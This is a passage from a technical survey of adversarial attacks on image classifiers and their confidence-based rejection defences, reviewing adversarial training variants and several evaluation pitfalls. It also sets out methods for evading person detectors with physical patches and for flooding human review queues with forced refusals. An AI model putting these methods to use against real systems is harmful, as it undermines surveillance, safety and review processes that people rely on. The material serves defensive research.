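With a margin of 5, the new attack made the classifier more confident in the wrong class than it had been in the right class on the clean images, where its confidence averaged 0.908. However, the change to the images was about 43% larger and the success rate was 5 percentage points lower. Part of that drop occurred because Zhang and colleagues did not count misclassified images as successes if they fell short of the chosen margin. This may also be why the distortion of the adapted attack fell at first as the margin rose, since the hardest images would have dropped out of the average.

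The distribution of confidence shifted as well as the average. At a margin of zero, the classifier had low confidence on many attacked images, so a threshold would have rejected them. At a margin of 5, Zhang and colleagues found that no threshold on confidence could separate attacked images from clean ones.

A longer search also made the new attack more successful. With the margin held at zero, its success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.3% with a short search to 98.6% with a long one, while the distortion stayed almost the same. On photographs of traffic signs, where the codewords were twice as long, success rose from 40.3% to 93.3%. The adapted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack reached only 42.3% on the traffic signs with the same long search. The long search took around 800 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics processor.

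All the ratios in the table come from the same classifier design on the same task, yet they range from 2.69 to 0.91. If a high ratio indicated robustness, the design would look robust in the first row and weak in the last. Confidence ratios from papers that used different attacks therefore cannot be compared, because the margin, the budget and the length of the search can affect the ratio as much as the defence does. Even two papers that report using the "Carlini and Wagner" attack may have used different margins.

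### How easily a second attack changes the answer

Detectors that ignore confidence can also rely on attacks stopping early. In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) proposed attacking every incoming image and counting the steps needed to change the classifier's answer. Training tends to place ordinary images far from the boundary between classes, but most attacks leave an image just past it, so a second attack soon pushes the image back. The detector therefore treats a low step count as a sign of manipulation.

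To check the idea, they estimated the smallest change that would alter the classifier's answer, using a measure called the CLEVER score. It is too slow for a practical detector, taking about 450 seconds for a handwritten digit and 1,150 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, which is why they count attack steps instead. These were the average scores for 100 images from each collection:

| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
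|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.56 | 0.385 |
| FGSM | 0.109 | 0.274 |
| FGSM in repeated small steps | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

The signal is strongest against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimises the change to an image and so leaves it almost exactly on the boundary, but it can nearly vanish against a much cruder attack such as FGSM. On CIFAR-10, clean images scored 770 times as high as Carlini and Wagner's images but only 1.4 times as high as FGSM images, and the uncertainty ranges for clean and FGSM images overlap. FGSM takes one step of a fixed size, so it can land well beyond the boundary.

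An attacker who raises $\kappa$ also moves images away from the boundary. Zhao and colleagues argue that this takes a larger distortion, which a different detector can catch. They combined their step count with a detector for heavily altered images and with adversarial training, and report that the success rate of attacks designed against the defence fell from 72% to 0% on CIFAR-10. A similar combination reduced it from 100% to 0% on MNIST. These results support using signals that force the attacker into a trade-off, but they do not show that the step count alone would withstand such attacks. A success rate of zero is also weak evidence if the search for attacks was weak, as the traffic-sign results on output codes illustrate.

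### What to report about a threshold

Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot proposed plotting two rates against each other as the threshold changes: the share of clean inputs that the classifier accepts and gets right, and the share of attacked inputs that it accepts and gets wrong. The plot shows how many correct answers are lost in reducing attack success. A good defence keeps the first rate high and the second low.

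The ten clean images and ten fooled images from the earlier worked example show how much the curve depends on the attack. In the last column, the attacker has raised the classifier's confidence on every altered image to 0.99.

| Threshold | Clean images accepted and right | Failures, original attack | Failures, all pushed to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 0.85 | 80% | 20% | 100% |
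| 0.96 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.995 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The defender can stop every failure from the original attack and still answer half of the clean images, but stopping every failure from the stronger attack requires rejecting nine in ten correct answers.

The curve shows the available trade-offs, but the main result should come from a single threshold, fixed beforehand on clean data and reported with its false rejection rate.

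When several attacks are available, evaluators should combine them image by image, which Goodfellow calls attack bundling. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on half of the images and another fools it on the other half. Each attack has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image. If a hundred attacks each fool the classifier on a different one of a hundred images, the highest individual rate is 1% and the true rate is 100%. With a rejection threshold, the attacker keeps the altered version of each image that gets the most confident wrong answer, as Stutz and colleagues did. One set of altered images is then enough to plot attack success at every threshold above 0.5.

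Goodfellow illustrated this on an MNIST classifier that had some resistance to attack. A search with 1,000 steps was stronger than one with 40, combining both with random noise was slightly stronger still, and repeating the searches from several random starting points made the attack stronger again. He recommends that a paper arguing for a defence show only the curve for the strongest combination, because readers who see several curves may judge the defence by the best-looking one. Even that curve gives only a lower limit on the true failure rate.

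Bundling assumes that the attacker can try many versions of an image before using one. A service might ban an account that does this, but an attacker with a copy of the classifier can test them privately. If the classifier's answers vary randomly, the attacker can choose the version that works best on average over several runs. Bundling may be unrealistic, though, when an attacker sees the image only moments before having to alter it.

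The choice of dataset can also make a defence look stronger than it is, so a threshold's success on MNIST is weak evidence that it will work on other images. Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot found that simple defences did well under MaxConfidence on MNIST but not on CIFAR. One likely reason is that most pixels in a handwritten digit are nearly black or nearly white. An attack with the common MNIST budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3 and lower a white one from 1 to no less than 0.7, so rounding at 0.5 restores both. Colour photographs contain many values in between, so such rounding would not work on them. Zhang and colleagues also found MNIST harder to attack than CIFAR-10, with their longest search succeeding on 72.3% of digits and 98.6% of photographs.

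Some recent evaluations meet several of these requirements. In 2025, Yun and colleagues fixed the false positive rate before attacking their own suspicion score. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, from August 2026, also kept its threshold fixed under attack, and it measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted answers averaged over all levels of coverage. This area does not depend on any one threshold, so an unlucky choice of threshold cannot explain its rise from 0.30 on clean images to 0.80 under attack. The area more than doubled in every combination of model and dataset.

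## Training classifiers to be less confident on attacked inputs

A defender can also train the classifier to be less confident in its wrong answers on attacked inputs, so that a rejection threshold can catch them.

### Confidence after adversarial training

Adversarial training already makes classifiers less confident on attacked inputs to some extent. For each training image, an attack searches for the altered version with the highest loss, and training then adjusts the network to lower that loss. The usual loss is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the right class.

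*Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* proves that this limits confident mistakes more tightly than hesitant ones. If an altered version gives a wrong class a probability of at least $p$, the right class has at most $1-p$, so the loss is at least $-\ln(1-p)$. When the worst-case loss averages $L$ over all images, the share of images with such a version is therefore at most

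$$\frac{L}{-\ln(1-p)}$$

If the average loss $L$ on attacked images is 0.5, at most 72% of them can be misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.5, 22% with at least 0.9, and 11% with at least 0.99. Ordinary training gives no such limit, because it lowers the loss only on unaltered images. In practice $L$ is not known exactly, because it is measured only on the attacks found during training, and only on the training images.

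The same researchers tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a network trained to withstand $L_\infty$ changes of up to about 0.03. They attacked each of 1,000 test images that the network classified correctly towards every wrong class and kept the most confident wrong answer, much as MaxConfidence does. The table gives attack success at three confidence thresholds.

| Attack budget | No threshold | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
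|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 9% | 3.8% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 26.8% | 16.0% |

On a network with ordinary training, attacks succeeded 99.3% of the time even at the smallest budget, and a threshold of 0.99 lowered this only to 98.9%. Adversarial training therefore made the threshold useful, but mainly against small changes. The 0.90 threshold stopped four in five of the successful attacks at a budget of 0.010, but only one in seven at 0.030, the size of change used in training. The thresholds also rejected many correct answers, 10% to 13% of clean images at 0.90 and 24% to 27% at 0.99.

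In a separate test with a budget of 0.030, a modified version of Carlini and Wagner's attack found wrong answers with at least 0.9 confidence for 277 of 300 images on the ordinary network and 26 of 300 (about 9%) on the adversarially trained one. The attack in the table reached that confidence on 29.7% of images with the same adversarially trained network and budget, so the modified attack probably missed many confident mistakes. The two samples differ slightly, since the 300 images could include some that the network already got wrong, but this should not lower the count.

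The researchers suggest two reasons why confidence stops being useful near 0.03. Gradient descent may search only a small part of such a large neighbourhood during training. The neighbourhood also contains images that are close to random noise, for which a confident answer makes little sense. They propose training the classifier to give confident, correct answers only within a small distance of each image, perhaps 0.01, and to have low confidence beyond it.

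### Low confidence as a training target

Standard adversarial training teaches a network to give confident, correct answers everywhere within the perturbation budget but does not constrain its answers beyond it, so confident mistakes can begin just outside. Stutz and colleagues' confidence-calibrated adversarial training instead teaches the network to become less confident as an attack moves an image away from the original. They expected low confidence to extend to unfamiliar regions more easily than a confident answer, which would be right in some places and wrong in others.

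Each round of training works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and leave half of them unaltered.
2. For each image in the other half, search within the budget $\epsilon$ for the change $\delta$ that gives any wrong class the highest probability.
3. Measure the size of the change and compute the weight $\lambda$, which says how much of the true label to keep:

$$\lambda = \left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

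4. Set the target for the altered image to $\lambda$ times the true label plus $1-\lambda$ times an even spread over all $K$ classes.
5. Adjust the network so that its outputs move towards these targets on the altered images and towards the ordinary labels on the clean ones.

The exponent $\rho$ controls how fast the target loses its confidence. Stutz and his co-authors used $\rho = 10$. With ten classes and a budget of 0.03, the targets are:

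| Largest change to a pixel value | Weight $\lambda$ | Target for the true class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| 0.006 | 0.107 | 0.197 | 0.089 |
| 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

A change of 0.003 is less than one brightness level out of 256, yet it lowers the target for the true class to 0.414, compared with 0.91 if $\rho = 1$. The drop is deliberately steep so that the target is almost flat near the edge of the budget, and training therefore does little to encourage high confidence beyond it. But this also trains the network to give low confidence on slightly altered images that it could have classified correctly, which an attacker who only wants refusals can exploit.

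A small example from the paper shows how this can avoid a conflict in standard adversarial training. Suppose there are only two possible images, exactly $\epsilon$ apart and of different classes, and one makes up 30% of the data. An attacker can turn either image into the other, so standard adversarial training trains the classifier on both labels for each image. The classifier learns to predict the more common class for both and gets 30% of clean inputs wrong. The new targets favor no class for an image altered by the full budget, so only the clean images determine the predictions and the error is zero.

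### Attacks seen and not seen in training

Stutz and colleagues compared the method with standard adversarial training on the same mixture of clean and attacked images. Both classifiers could reject inputs, with thresholds set at a false rejection rate of at most 1%. Training used only $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.03. The tests also included larger changes, other norms such as $L_1$, which limits the sum of all pixel changes, and an attack that can repaint a border three pixels wide. The figures are robust errors, so lower is better.

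| Attack and budget | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, low-confidence targets | SVHN, standard | SVHN, low-confidence targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, 0.03 (seen) | 62.7% | 68.4% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| $L_\infty$, 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| $L_2$, 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| $L_1$, 24 | 98.4% | 58.8% | 99.5% | 31.7% |
| $L_0$, 10 | 74.4% | 23.0% | 73.6% | 3.5% |
| Repainted border | 78.7% | 66.1% | 33.6% | 3.7% |

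The new targets helped most against types of attack that the network had not seen in training. Against the attack used in training, they helped on SVHN but did slightly worse than the standard method on CIFAR-10. The network trained with them had an error of 68.4% on CIFAR-10, so on about two in three images it was still wrong and confident enough to pass the rejection threshold. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against consistency under attack, had an error of 43.5% in the same test, though its network had about ten times as many parameters. Its error rose to 70.9% under the $L_2$ attack and 96.9% under $L_1$.

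The method also worked well on meaningless images, which an attack produced by altering random noise to raise the classifier's confidence as much as possible. Classifiers trained with low-confidence targets accepted none of these images on MNIST, SVHN or CIFAR-10, while those trained with standard adversarial training accepted 75% to 100% of them.

These results depend on a long search for confident mistakes. Near the edge of the budget, the network's output is almost flat, so its gradient gives an attacker little guidance. Stutz and colleagues therefore let their attack take up to 1,000 steps, whereas 200 were enough against standard adversarial training. The attack accepted a step only if it raised confidence in a wrong class, and otherwise tried a smaller one. On SVHN, the best single run against their classifier gave an error of 23.6%, but combining all 84 runs image by image raised it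 to 39.1%. For standard adversarial training, the error rose only from 52.1% to 56.0%. They take the larger gap as a sign that their classifier is harder to attack. Even the best single run against it missed two fifths of the errors that the combined runs found, and a longer search might find more.

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* later retrained the low-confidence method on CIFAR-10 and tested it against other attacks with a budget of 8/255. The rejection thresholds accepted at least 95% of correctly classified inputs. Under ordinary projected gradient descent, 51.7% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 57.6% for TRADES. An attack that targets each wrong class in turn lowered these figures to 34.2% and 53.7%. The low-confidence method's drop in accuracy was more than four times as large as that of TRADES.

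None of these attacks tried to pass the threshold, so the comparison is no harsher than the original one. The 34.2% accuracy is close to the 31.6% implied by the original error of 68.4%, although the thresholds and networks differed. The later tests also support part of the claim about unseen attacks. When the budget doubled to 16/255, the low-confidence method had 45.1% accuracy, against 37.6% for TRADES. Under a small $L_2$ attack, their accuracies were within one percentage point.

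### True and rectified confidence

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics* starts from true confidence, which is the probability the classifier gives to the real class, whether or not it chooses that class. Suppose a classifier assigns a photograph of a dog probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for fox. Its confidence is 0.70 and its true confidence is 0.20.

When the answer is right, the confidence equals the true confidence, which is the probability given to the real class. When the answer is wrong and its confidence is above one half, all the other classes, including the real one, share less than one half. So among answers with a confidence above one half, the true confidence is above one half exactly when the answer is right. No attack can change this, because the probabilities always add up to 1.

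A threshold on true confidence would therefore be a perfect filter, but computing true confidence requires knowing the right answer. The researchers used it to show how much a good substitute could improve accuracy. They attacked an adversarially trained network with ten steps of projected gradient descent, after which 53.6% of its answers were right. Rejecting answers with low confidence raised accuracy among the rest to 57.2%, while rejecting those with low true confidence would have raised it to 88.8%. On a network with ordinary training, rejecting answers with low confidence lowered accuracy from 0.22% to 0.18%.

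Their substitute is rectified confidence, which multiplies confidence by a learned correction $A$ between 0 and 1:

$$R(x) = \text{confidence}(x)\times A(x)$$

A small extra network computes $A$ from the features in the classifier's last layer. During adversarial training, this network learns to make $R$ match true confidence. The ideal correction $A^*$ is true confidence divided by confidence. It is 1 for every right answer and $0.20/0.70$, or about 0.29, for the dog photograph.

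The separation theorem specifies how accurate the correction has to be. It applies to two inputs that both have a confidence above $1/(2-\xi)$, where $0 \le \xi < 1$, and on which $A$ is within $\xi/2$ of its ideal value. If the classifier gets one of them right and the other wrong, $R$ is above one half for the right one and below one half for the wrong one.

For the right answer, $A^* = 1$, so $A$ is at least $1-\xi/2$ and

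$$R > \frac{1}{2-\xi}\left(1-\frac{\xi}{2}\right)=\frac{1}{2}$$

For the wrong answer, write $m$ for its confidence. Its true confidence is at most $1-m$, and the error in $A$ adds at most $m\xi/2$ to $R$, so

$$R \le 1-m+\frac{m\xi}{2} = 1-m\left(1-\frac{\xi}{2}\right) < \frac{1}{2}$$

The paper also allows an error limit on a logarithmic scale, which leads to the same result. A stricter confidence threshold makes the condition on $A$ easier to meet:

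| $\xi$ | Required confidence | Allowed error in $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | above 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | above 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | above 0.91 | 0.45 |

In the dog example, with $\xi = 0.5$, the correction may range from about 0.04 to 0.54. The rectified confidence is then at most 0.38, so a classifier with a cut-off of one half rejects the answer.

The theorem does not show that $A$ is accurate on attacked inputs. An attacker can search for an image that fools the classifier and also makes the correction too high, which falls outside the theorem's conditions. Tramèr's reduction suggests that ruling out such images would be hard, because if $A$ met the condition on every altered version of an image and the classifier accepted the clean version, the combined rule would be a robust detector. The researchers argue that learning $A$ to within a coarse error may still be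 easier than learning to classify robustly. In their test, only about half of the attacked images met the theorem's conditions.

In the main experiments, the classifier rejects inputs using rectified confidence alone rather than the pair of thresholds in the theorem. When attacks targeted only the classifier, using rectified confidence instead of ordinary confidence raised accuracy among accepted answers by 0.5 to 2.9 percentage points across three kinds of adversarial training. This is a small part of the gap between ordinary confidence and true confidence.

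They also designed five adaptive attacks that tried to raise the rectified score while causing a mistake. They report that their method still did better than the alternatives, but they published its results as curves without exact figures. A network with standard adversarial training that rejected inputs based on ordinary confidence had an accuracy of 56.7% under the weakest of the attacks and 52.2% under one that tried every wrong class and maximised confidence.

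Another adaptive test measured how large a change an attacker needs to both fool the classifier and get a score above the median for the training images. For rectified confidence on CIFAR-10, the smallest successful $L_\infty$ change was 2.6 times as large as the change needed to fool the classifier alone. Against a detector that uses the overall size of the logits, the attacker needed nearly the same increase, and the final change was only 3% smaller. Under the $L_2$ norm, rectified confidence's advantage over that detector rose to 36%. But a threshold at the median would reject about half of the training images, so an attacker would need a smaller change to pass a usable threshold.

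### Evidential adversarial training

In July 2026, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt proposed in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* training a network to output an evidence score of zero or more for each class. Adding 1 to each score and dividing by the new total gives the class probabilities. With three classes, evidence of 17, 0 and 0 gives probabilities of 18/20, 1/20 and 1/20, so the confidence is 0.90. Evidence of 1, 0 and 0 gives a confidence of 0.50, and no evidence gives each class a probability of one third. The suspicion score is the entropy of these probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.

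On clean images, training rewards evidence for the right class and penalises evidence for the others. An attack then searches within the budget for the altered image whose evidence differs most from that of the original, whether or not the predicted class changes. A second penalty reduces this difference. Unlike training with low-confidence targets, this method aims to keep the classifier as confident on an attacked image as on the original.

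Comparing the logarithms of the scores (evidence plus 1) makes it possible to limit how much an attack can change the answer. If an attack changes none of these logarithms by more than 0.1, it cannot change any class probability by more than a factor of $e^{0.2}$, or about 22%. Training encourages small changes in the logarithms but does not guarantee them.

The main measure in the comparison is AUGRC, for which lower is better. At any threshold, one can count the wrong answers that pass as a share of all inputs, and AUGRC averages this share over all levels of coverage. It depends on both the error rate $e$ and the AUROC:

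$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{e^2}{2} + e(1-e)(1-\text{AUROC})$$

These results are for four methods on CIFAR-10, attacked with AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. AUROC here compares wrong answers with right ones in the same test, not attacked inputs with clean ones. IKL-AT is a recent method that, like TRADES, trains for consistent answers under attack. The version of TRADES here also perturbs the network's parameters during training.

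| Training | Accuracy, clean / attacked | AUROC, clean / attacked | AUGRC, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 85.11% / 51.63% | 86.78% / 97.49% | 2.79% / 12.32% |
| TRADES | 84.89% / 55.85% | 81.03% / 93.88% | 3.58% / 11.26% |
| IKL-AT | 85.04% / 56.18% | 81.42% / 93.21% | 3.48% / 11.27% |
| Evidential | 88.16% / 55.38% | 85.68% / 96.98% | 2.20% / 10.70% |

The evidential method had the best AUGRC on both clean and attacked images. Its advantage over standard adversarial training came from making fewer mistakes, since its AUROC was slightly lower in both tests. A more robust classifier does not always have more informative confidence. TRADES and IKL-AT were harder to fool than the standard method but less reliable at giving their mistakes lower confidence than their correct answers.

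In a test with a different way of varying the training images, the method's mean AUGRC over clean and attacked images was 6.67%, compared with 7.93% for standard adversarial training (lower is better). When the network's parameters were not perturbed during training, the method's AUGRC rose to 8.21%, worse than standard adversarial training. Replacing the attack on the evidence with an ordinary one lowered AUGRC to 6.38%, so the improvement did not come from the special attack.

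### Why AUROC can be higher under attack

With standard adversarial training, the AUROC for detecting mistakes was 86.78% on clean images but 97.49% under AutoAttack, probably because the attack changes which images count as right and wrong answers. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics* notes that AutoAttack returns an altered image when it succeeds and the original image when it fails. The right answers in the attacked test are therefore answers to clean images on which every attack failed, and the classifier is probably very confident about most of them. Most of the images it had classified correctly but with low confidence are now among the wrong answers.

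In an invented example, a classifier gets 84 of 100 clean images right, 50 with a confidence of 0.95 and 34 with 0.60. It gets 16 wrong, 8 with a confidence of 0.80 and 8 with 0.50. A mistake has higher confidence than a right answer only when the mistake is at 0.80 and the right answer is at 0.60, so the AUROC is about 80%. An attack then makes the classifier misclassify the 34 images it had got right at 0.60, now with a confidence of 0.50, and leaves the others unchanged. Every remaining right answer now has higher confidence than every mistake, so the AUROC rises to 100%. If the attack had instead raised the confidence on those 34 images to 0.97, the AUROC would have been 32%, with the same number of mistakes.

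AutoAttack is designed to change the predicted class, not to reach 0.97, and none of the attacks that Sournac and colleagues describe in their evaluation was designed to lower the suspicion score. The AUROC of 97.49% is therefore no evidence that a threshold would withstand an attacker who knows about it.

Even a different attack of the ordinary kind gives a much less favourable result. Projected gradient descent with 100 steps normally leaves every image altered, including those the classifier still gets right, so it can lower confidence in right answers too. In one setting, standard adversarial training had an AUGRC of 12.20% under AutoAttack and 15.54% under projected gradient descent. In Sournac et al.'s results for two other methods, projected gradient descent caused fewer mistakes on average than AutoAttack. If that also holds for standard adversarial training, the formula above implies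 that its AUROC under projected gradient descent was at most 84%, compared with 97.14% under AutoAttack and 85.76% on clean images.

AUROC is also a poor guide to how many answers a classifier can safely give. With another set of training images, IKL-AT had an AUROC of 90.62% under AutoAttack and classified 55.38% of the images correctly. If it had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it could have answered 58% of the images with a 5% error rate among the accepted answers, but it could answer only 23% at that error rate.

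### Confidence on correct inputs

Training can lower confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones. In the experiment at the start of this section, a threshold of 0.90 rejected 2.8% of the correctly classified clean images on the ordinary network and at least 10% on the adversarially trained one. In the tests of true confidence, filtering gave 100% accuracy on clean images for an ordinary network but 96.55% for an adversarially trained one. A cut-off above one half would have removed every mistake, so the cut-off that kept 95% of the adversarially trained network's right answers must have been one half or lower. At least one in twenty of those right answers therefore had a confidence of one half or less.

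Training that lowers confidence on correct inputs can still reduce attack success without adding false rejections, provided that confidence on fooled inputs falls further and the defender resets the threshold. In the worked example with ten correct and ten fooled images, a threshold of 0.60 gave an attack success of 50% and no false rejections. If retraining lowers confidence by 0.05 on every correct image and by 0.20 on every fooled one, the old threshold rejects one of the ten correct images. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 accepts all ten again, with an attack success of 30%. The confidence ratio rises from 1.16 to 1.26.

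Only altered images get low-confidence targets, and training still rewards confident answers on the clean half of each batch. On CIFAR-10, this preserved accuracy better than standard adversarial training did. Without a threshold, the clean error was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for standard adversarial training and 8.3% for ordinary training. With the threshold, it fell to 6.7%, compared with 7.4% for ordinary training. The error on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded photographs was also lower, at 8.5% against 12.3%, but this counts only the photographs the network accepted and does not show how many it refused.

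Rectified confidence is ordinary confidence multiplied by a correction of at most 1, so it can never exceed ordinary confidence. A perfect correction equals 1 for a right answer and leaves its confidence unchanged, but a correction of 0.80 lowers a confidence of 0.90 to 0.72. The evidential method needs no separate correction, but its confidence on a clean image depends on the amount of evidence. With ten classes, a right answer needs an evidence score of 80 to reach a confidence of 0.90, even if the other classes have no evidence.

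None of these methods guarantees a high confidence ratio among the inputs that pass. If an attacker finds a few wrong answers with a confidence of 0.99, the ratio will be close to 1, even though training has made such answers much rarer.

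## Attacks that force rejection or corrupt the confidence value

Training a classifier to be less confident on altered images makes it easier for an attacker to get good images rejected. The attack success rate does not count these rejections, nor does it count attacks that change the confidence without changing any answer.

### The cost of refusing a barely altered image

Most studies of rejection count refusing an altered image as a success for the defence, however small the change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* argues that refusal often has drawbacks. If a self-driving car's classifier refuses a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, a person may have to set the speed, so the refusal is also a failure if the classifier could have read the sign correctly.

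The paper's main example is Stutz and colleagues' low-confidence training. On MNIST, with an attack budget of 0.4, a classifier trained this way refused 1.82% of clean digits and withstood attacks on 75.5% of them, if refusing an altered digit carried no penalty. But for 99.3% of the digits, an attacker could force a refusal with a change of at most 0.02, about five brightness levels out of 256. The training targets help explain this. With an exponent of 10 and a training budget of 0.3, the target for the true class has already dropped to 0.55 at a change of 0.02.

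The researchers therefore charge for a refusal according to the size $r$ of the change. One version, the step penalty, is 1 for changes up to a chosen fraction of the budget $\epsilon$ and 0 beyond it. The other, the ramp penalty, falls gradually:

$$\ell(r)=\left(1-\frac{r}{\epsilon}\right)^{t}$$

With a budget of eight brightness levels and $t=2$, the penalty for refusing an image is 1 if the image is clean, 0.77 if it was changed by one level, and 0.25 if it was changed by four. The penalty for accepting and misclassifying an image is always 1. The attacker picks the version with the highest penalty. The loss for an image is therefore 1 if the classifier accepts and misclassifies any version within the budget, and otherwise the penalty for the smallest change that leads to a refusal. The total robust loss is the average over all images.

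The table gives this loss for several defences, so lower is better. The second column counts rejections of inputs changed by up to 0.02 on MNIST, and uses the ramp penalty with $t=2$ on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | MNIST, refusing altered images free | MNIST, small changes count | CIFAR-10, refusing altered images free | CIFAR-10, ramp penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, confidence threshold | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
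| TRADES, confidence threshold | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| Rectified confidence | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.512 | 0.518 |
| Low-confidence training | 0.245 | 0.994 | 0.723 | 0.984 |
| Standard adversarial training, consistency check | 0.096 | 0.097 | 0.433 | 0.443 |

The MNIST attacks were larger than those used in training. Low-confidence training did far better against them than the other confidence-based methods when refusals were not penalized, but it lost almost all of this advantage when they were. On CIFAR-10, penalizing refusals barely changed the results of the other confidence-based methods. An attacker could already get a wrong answer past them on about half of the images, and on most of the rest a small change did not cause a refusal. At least in these tests, refusals that are easy to force are therefore mainly a problem with low-confidence training rather than with confidence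 thresholds in general.

The consistency check in the last row is the paper's own defence. Like the detector in Tramèr's reduction, it refuses an image if it finds a different predicted class nearby. Suppose every clean image is at least $3\epsilon/4$ from the nearest class boundary and the classifier refuses anything within $\epsilon/4$ of a boundary. A change of up to $\epsilon/2$ leaves the image at least $\epsilon/4$ from the boundary, so the classifier accepts it and answers correctly. A change of $\epsilon$ can move the image across the boundary, but by at most $\epsilon/4$, so the classifier refuses it.

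In practice, the check searches the neighbourhood with ten steps of projected gradient descent, which slows every answer. It also doesn't stop an attacker who has the full budget and only wants refusals. On CIFAR-10, the defence was robust on 56.7% of images when refusing altered ones carried no penalty, but on at most 44.4% when every refusal within the budget counted as an error. The attack that produced the lower figure reduced the classifier's confidence as far as it could. The researchers note that their penalties depend only on the size of the change, although the harm from a refusal can depend on what the image shows.

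### Filling the review queue

A stricter threshold makes it easier for an attacker to force a refusal. In the earlier two-class classifier, the right class's logit is 10 higher than the other's. The table shows how much an attacker must shift that lead to achieve each aim.

| Confidence threshold | Shift needed for a refusal | Shift needed for an accepted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 10 |
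| 0.95 | 7.1 | 12.9 |
| 0.99 | 5.4 | 14.6 |

Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 makes a confident mistake 13% harder to produce and a refusal 24% easier.

This matters most where people review the refused cases. In an invented example, a service refuses 100 of its 10,000 daily inputs, and its reviewers can handle 150 cases a day. An attacker sends 300 more images, each altered just enough for the classifier to refuse it. The reviewers now have 400 cases and cannot reach 250 of them, including many from ordinary users. The attack success rate is still zero, because the classifier refused every altered image. The service can shorten the queue by loosening the threshold, but then more wrong answers pass. In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested models that choose from a fixed list of answers. They recommend measuring both the extra review work that attacks create and the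 wrong answers that a threshold accepts.

### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image, gives each box a confidence and drops the boxes whose confidence is below a threshold. Nobody reviews the dropped boxes, so the rest of the system treats those objects as absent. Someone who wants to avoid detection by a surveillance camera needs only to lower the detector's confidence below the threshold.

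Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with a patterned square patch placed on a person's body, with sides half as long as the shorter side of the box around the person. They had full access to all six detectors and used 1,324 single-person photographs to design a separate patch for each detector. For three detectors, they designed the patches to lower the highest "person" confidence of any candidate box. The other three match regions of the image to a text description, and for these they designed the patches to lower the highest similarity between any region and the word "person". They also varied each patch's rotation and brightness so that it would work in different scenes.

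Liang and his co-authors then applied the patches to 331 new photographs. An attack succeeded if no accepted box matched the person. A box matched if the area it shared with the box around the person was at least half of the area the two covered together. A patch can also hide a person just by covering part of the body, so they counted only photographs in which the detector still found the person behind a plain grey square.

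Attack success rose with the threshold for all six detectors:

| Detector | Threshold of 0.1 | Usual threshold | Highest threshold tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 67.2% | 78.3% (at 0.5) | 83.8% (at 0.7) |
| YOLO26s | 40.7% | 65.3% (at 0.5) | 67.9% (at 0.7) |
| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7% | 61.9% (at 0.5) | 68.6% (at 0.7) |
| YOLO-World | 11.1% | 18.2% (at 0.3) | 23.1% (at 0.4) |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 4.5% | 63.6% (at 0.3) | 81.2% (at 0.4) |
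| Grounding DINO Base | 3.6% | 54.9% (at 0.3) | 77.4% (at 0.4) |

Here a higher threshold helps the attacker, because hiding from a detector requires pushing every correct box below the threshold, not producing a confident wrong answer. If the patch leaves the person's box with a confidence of 0.3, a detector with a threshold of 0.25 finds the person, but one with a threshold of 0.5 does not.

On a fixed set of patched photographs, attack success therefore cannot fall as the threshold rises. In the experiment, the size of the increase differed greatly between detectors. On YOLO11s, the patch usually pushed the person's confidence below 0.1, so lowering the threshold would help little. On Grounding DINO Base, the person's box often still had a confidence between 0.1 and 0.4, and lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.1 recovered most of the missed people.

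A looser threshold also accepts more boxes where there is no object. The scoring ignores these boxes, so the results don't measure how many false alarms a threshold of 0.1 would cause. An attacker might also want the detector to report an object that does not exist, and a looser threshold would make that easier.

Some patches caused a detector to draw a box in the wrong place. On street scenes from a separate collection, Liang and colleagues report that Grounding DINO Tiny missed 62.1% of the people at its usual threshold, but only 8.8% had no box at all. In the other cases, the detector drew a box on the patch or elsewhere with enough confidence to pass the threshold. The researchers think such errors may be more dangerous, because the rest of the system may not be able to tell them from correct detections.

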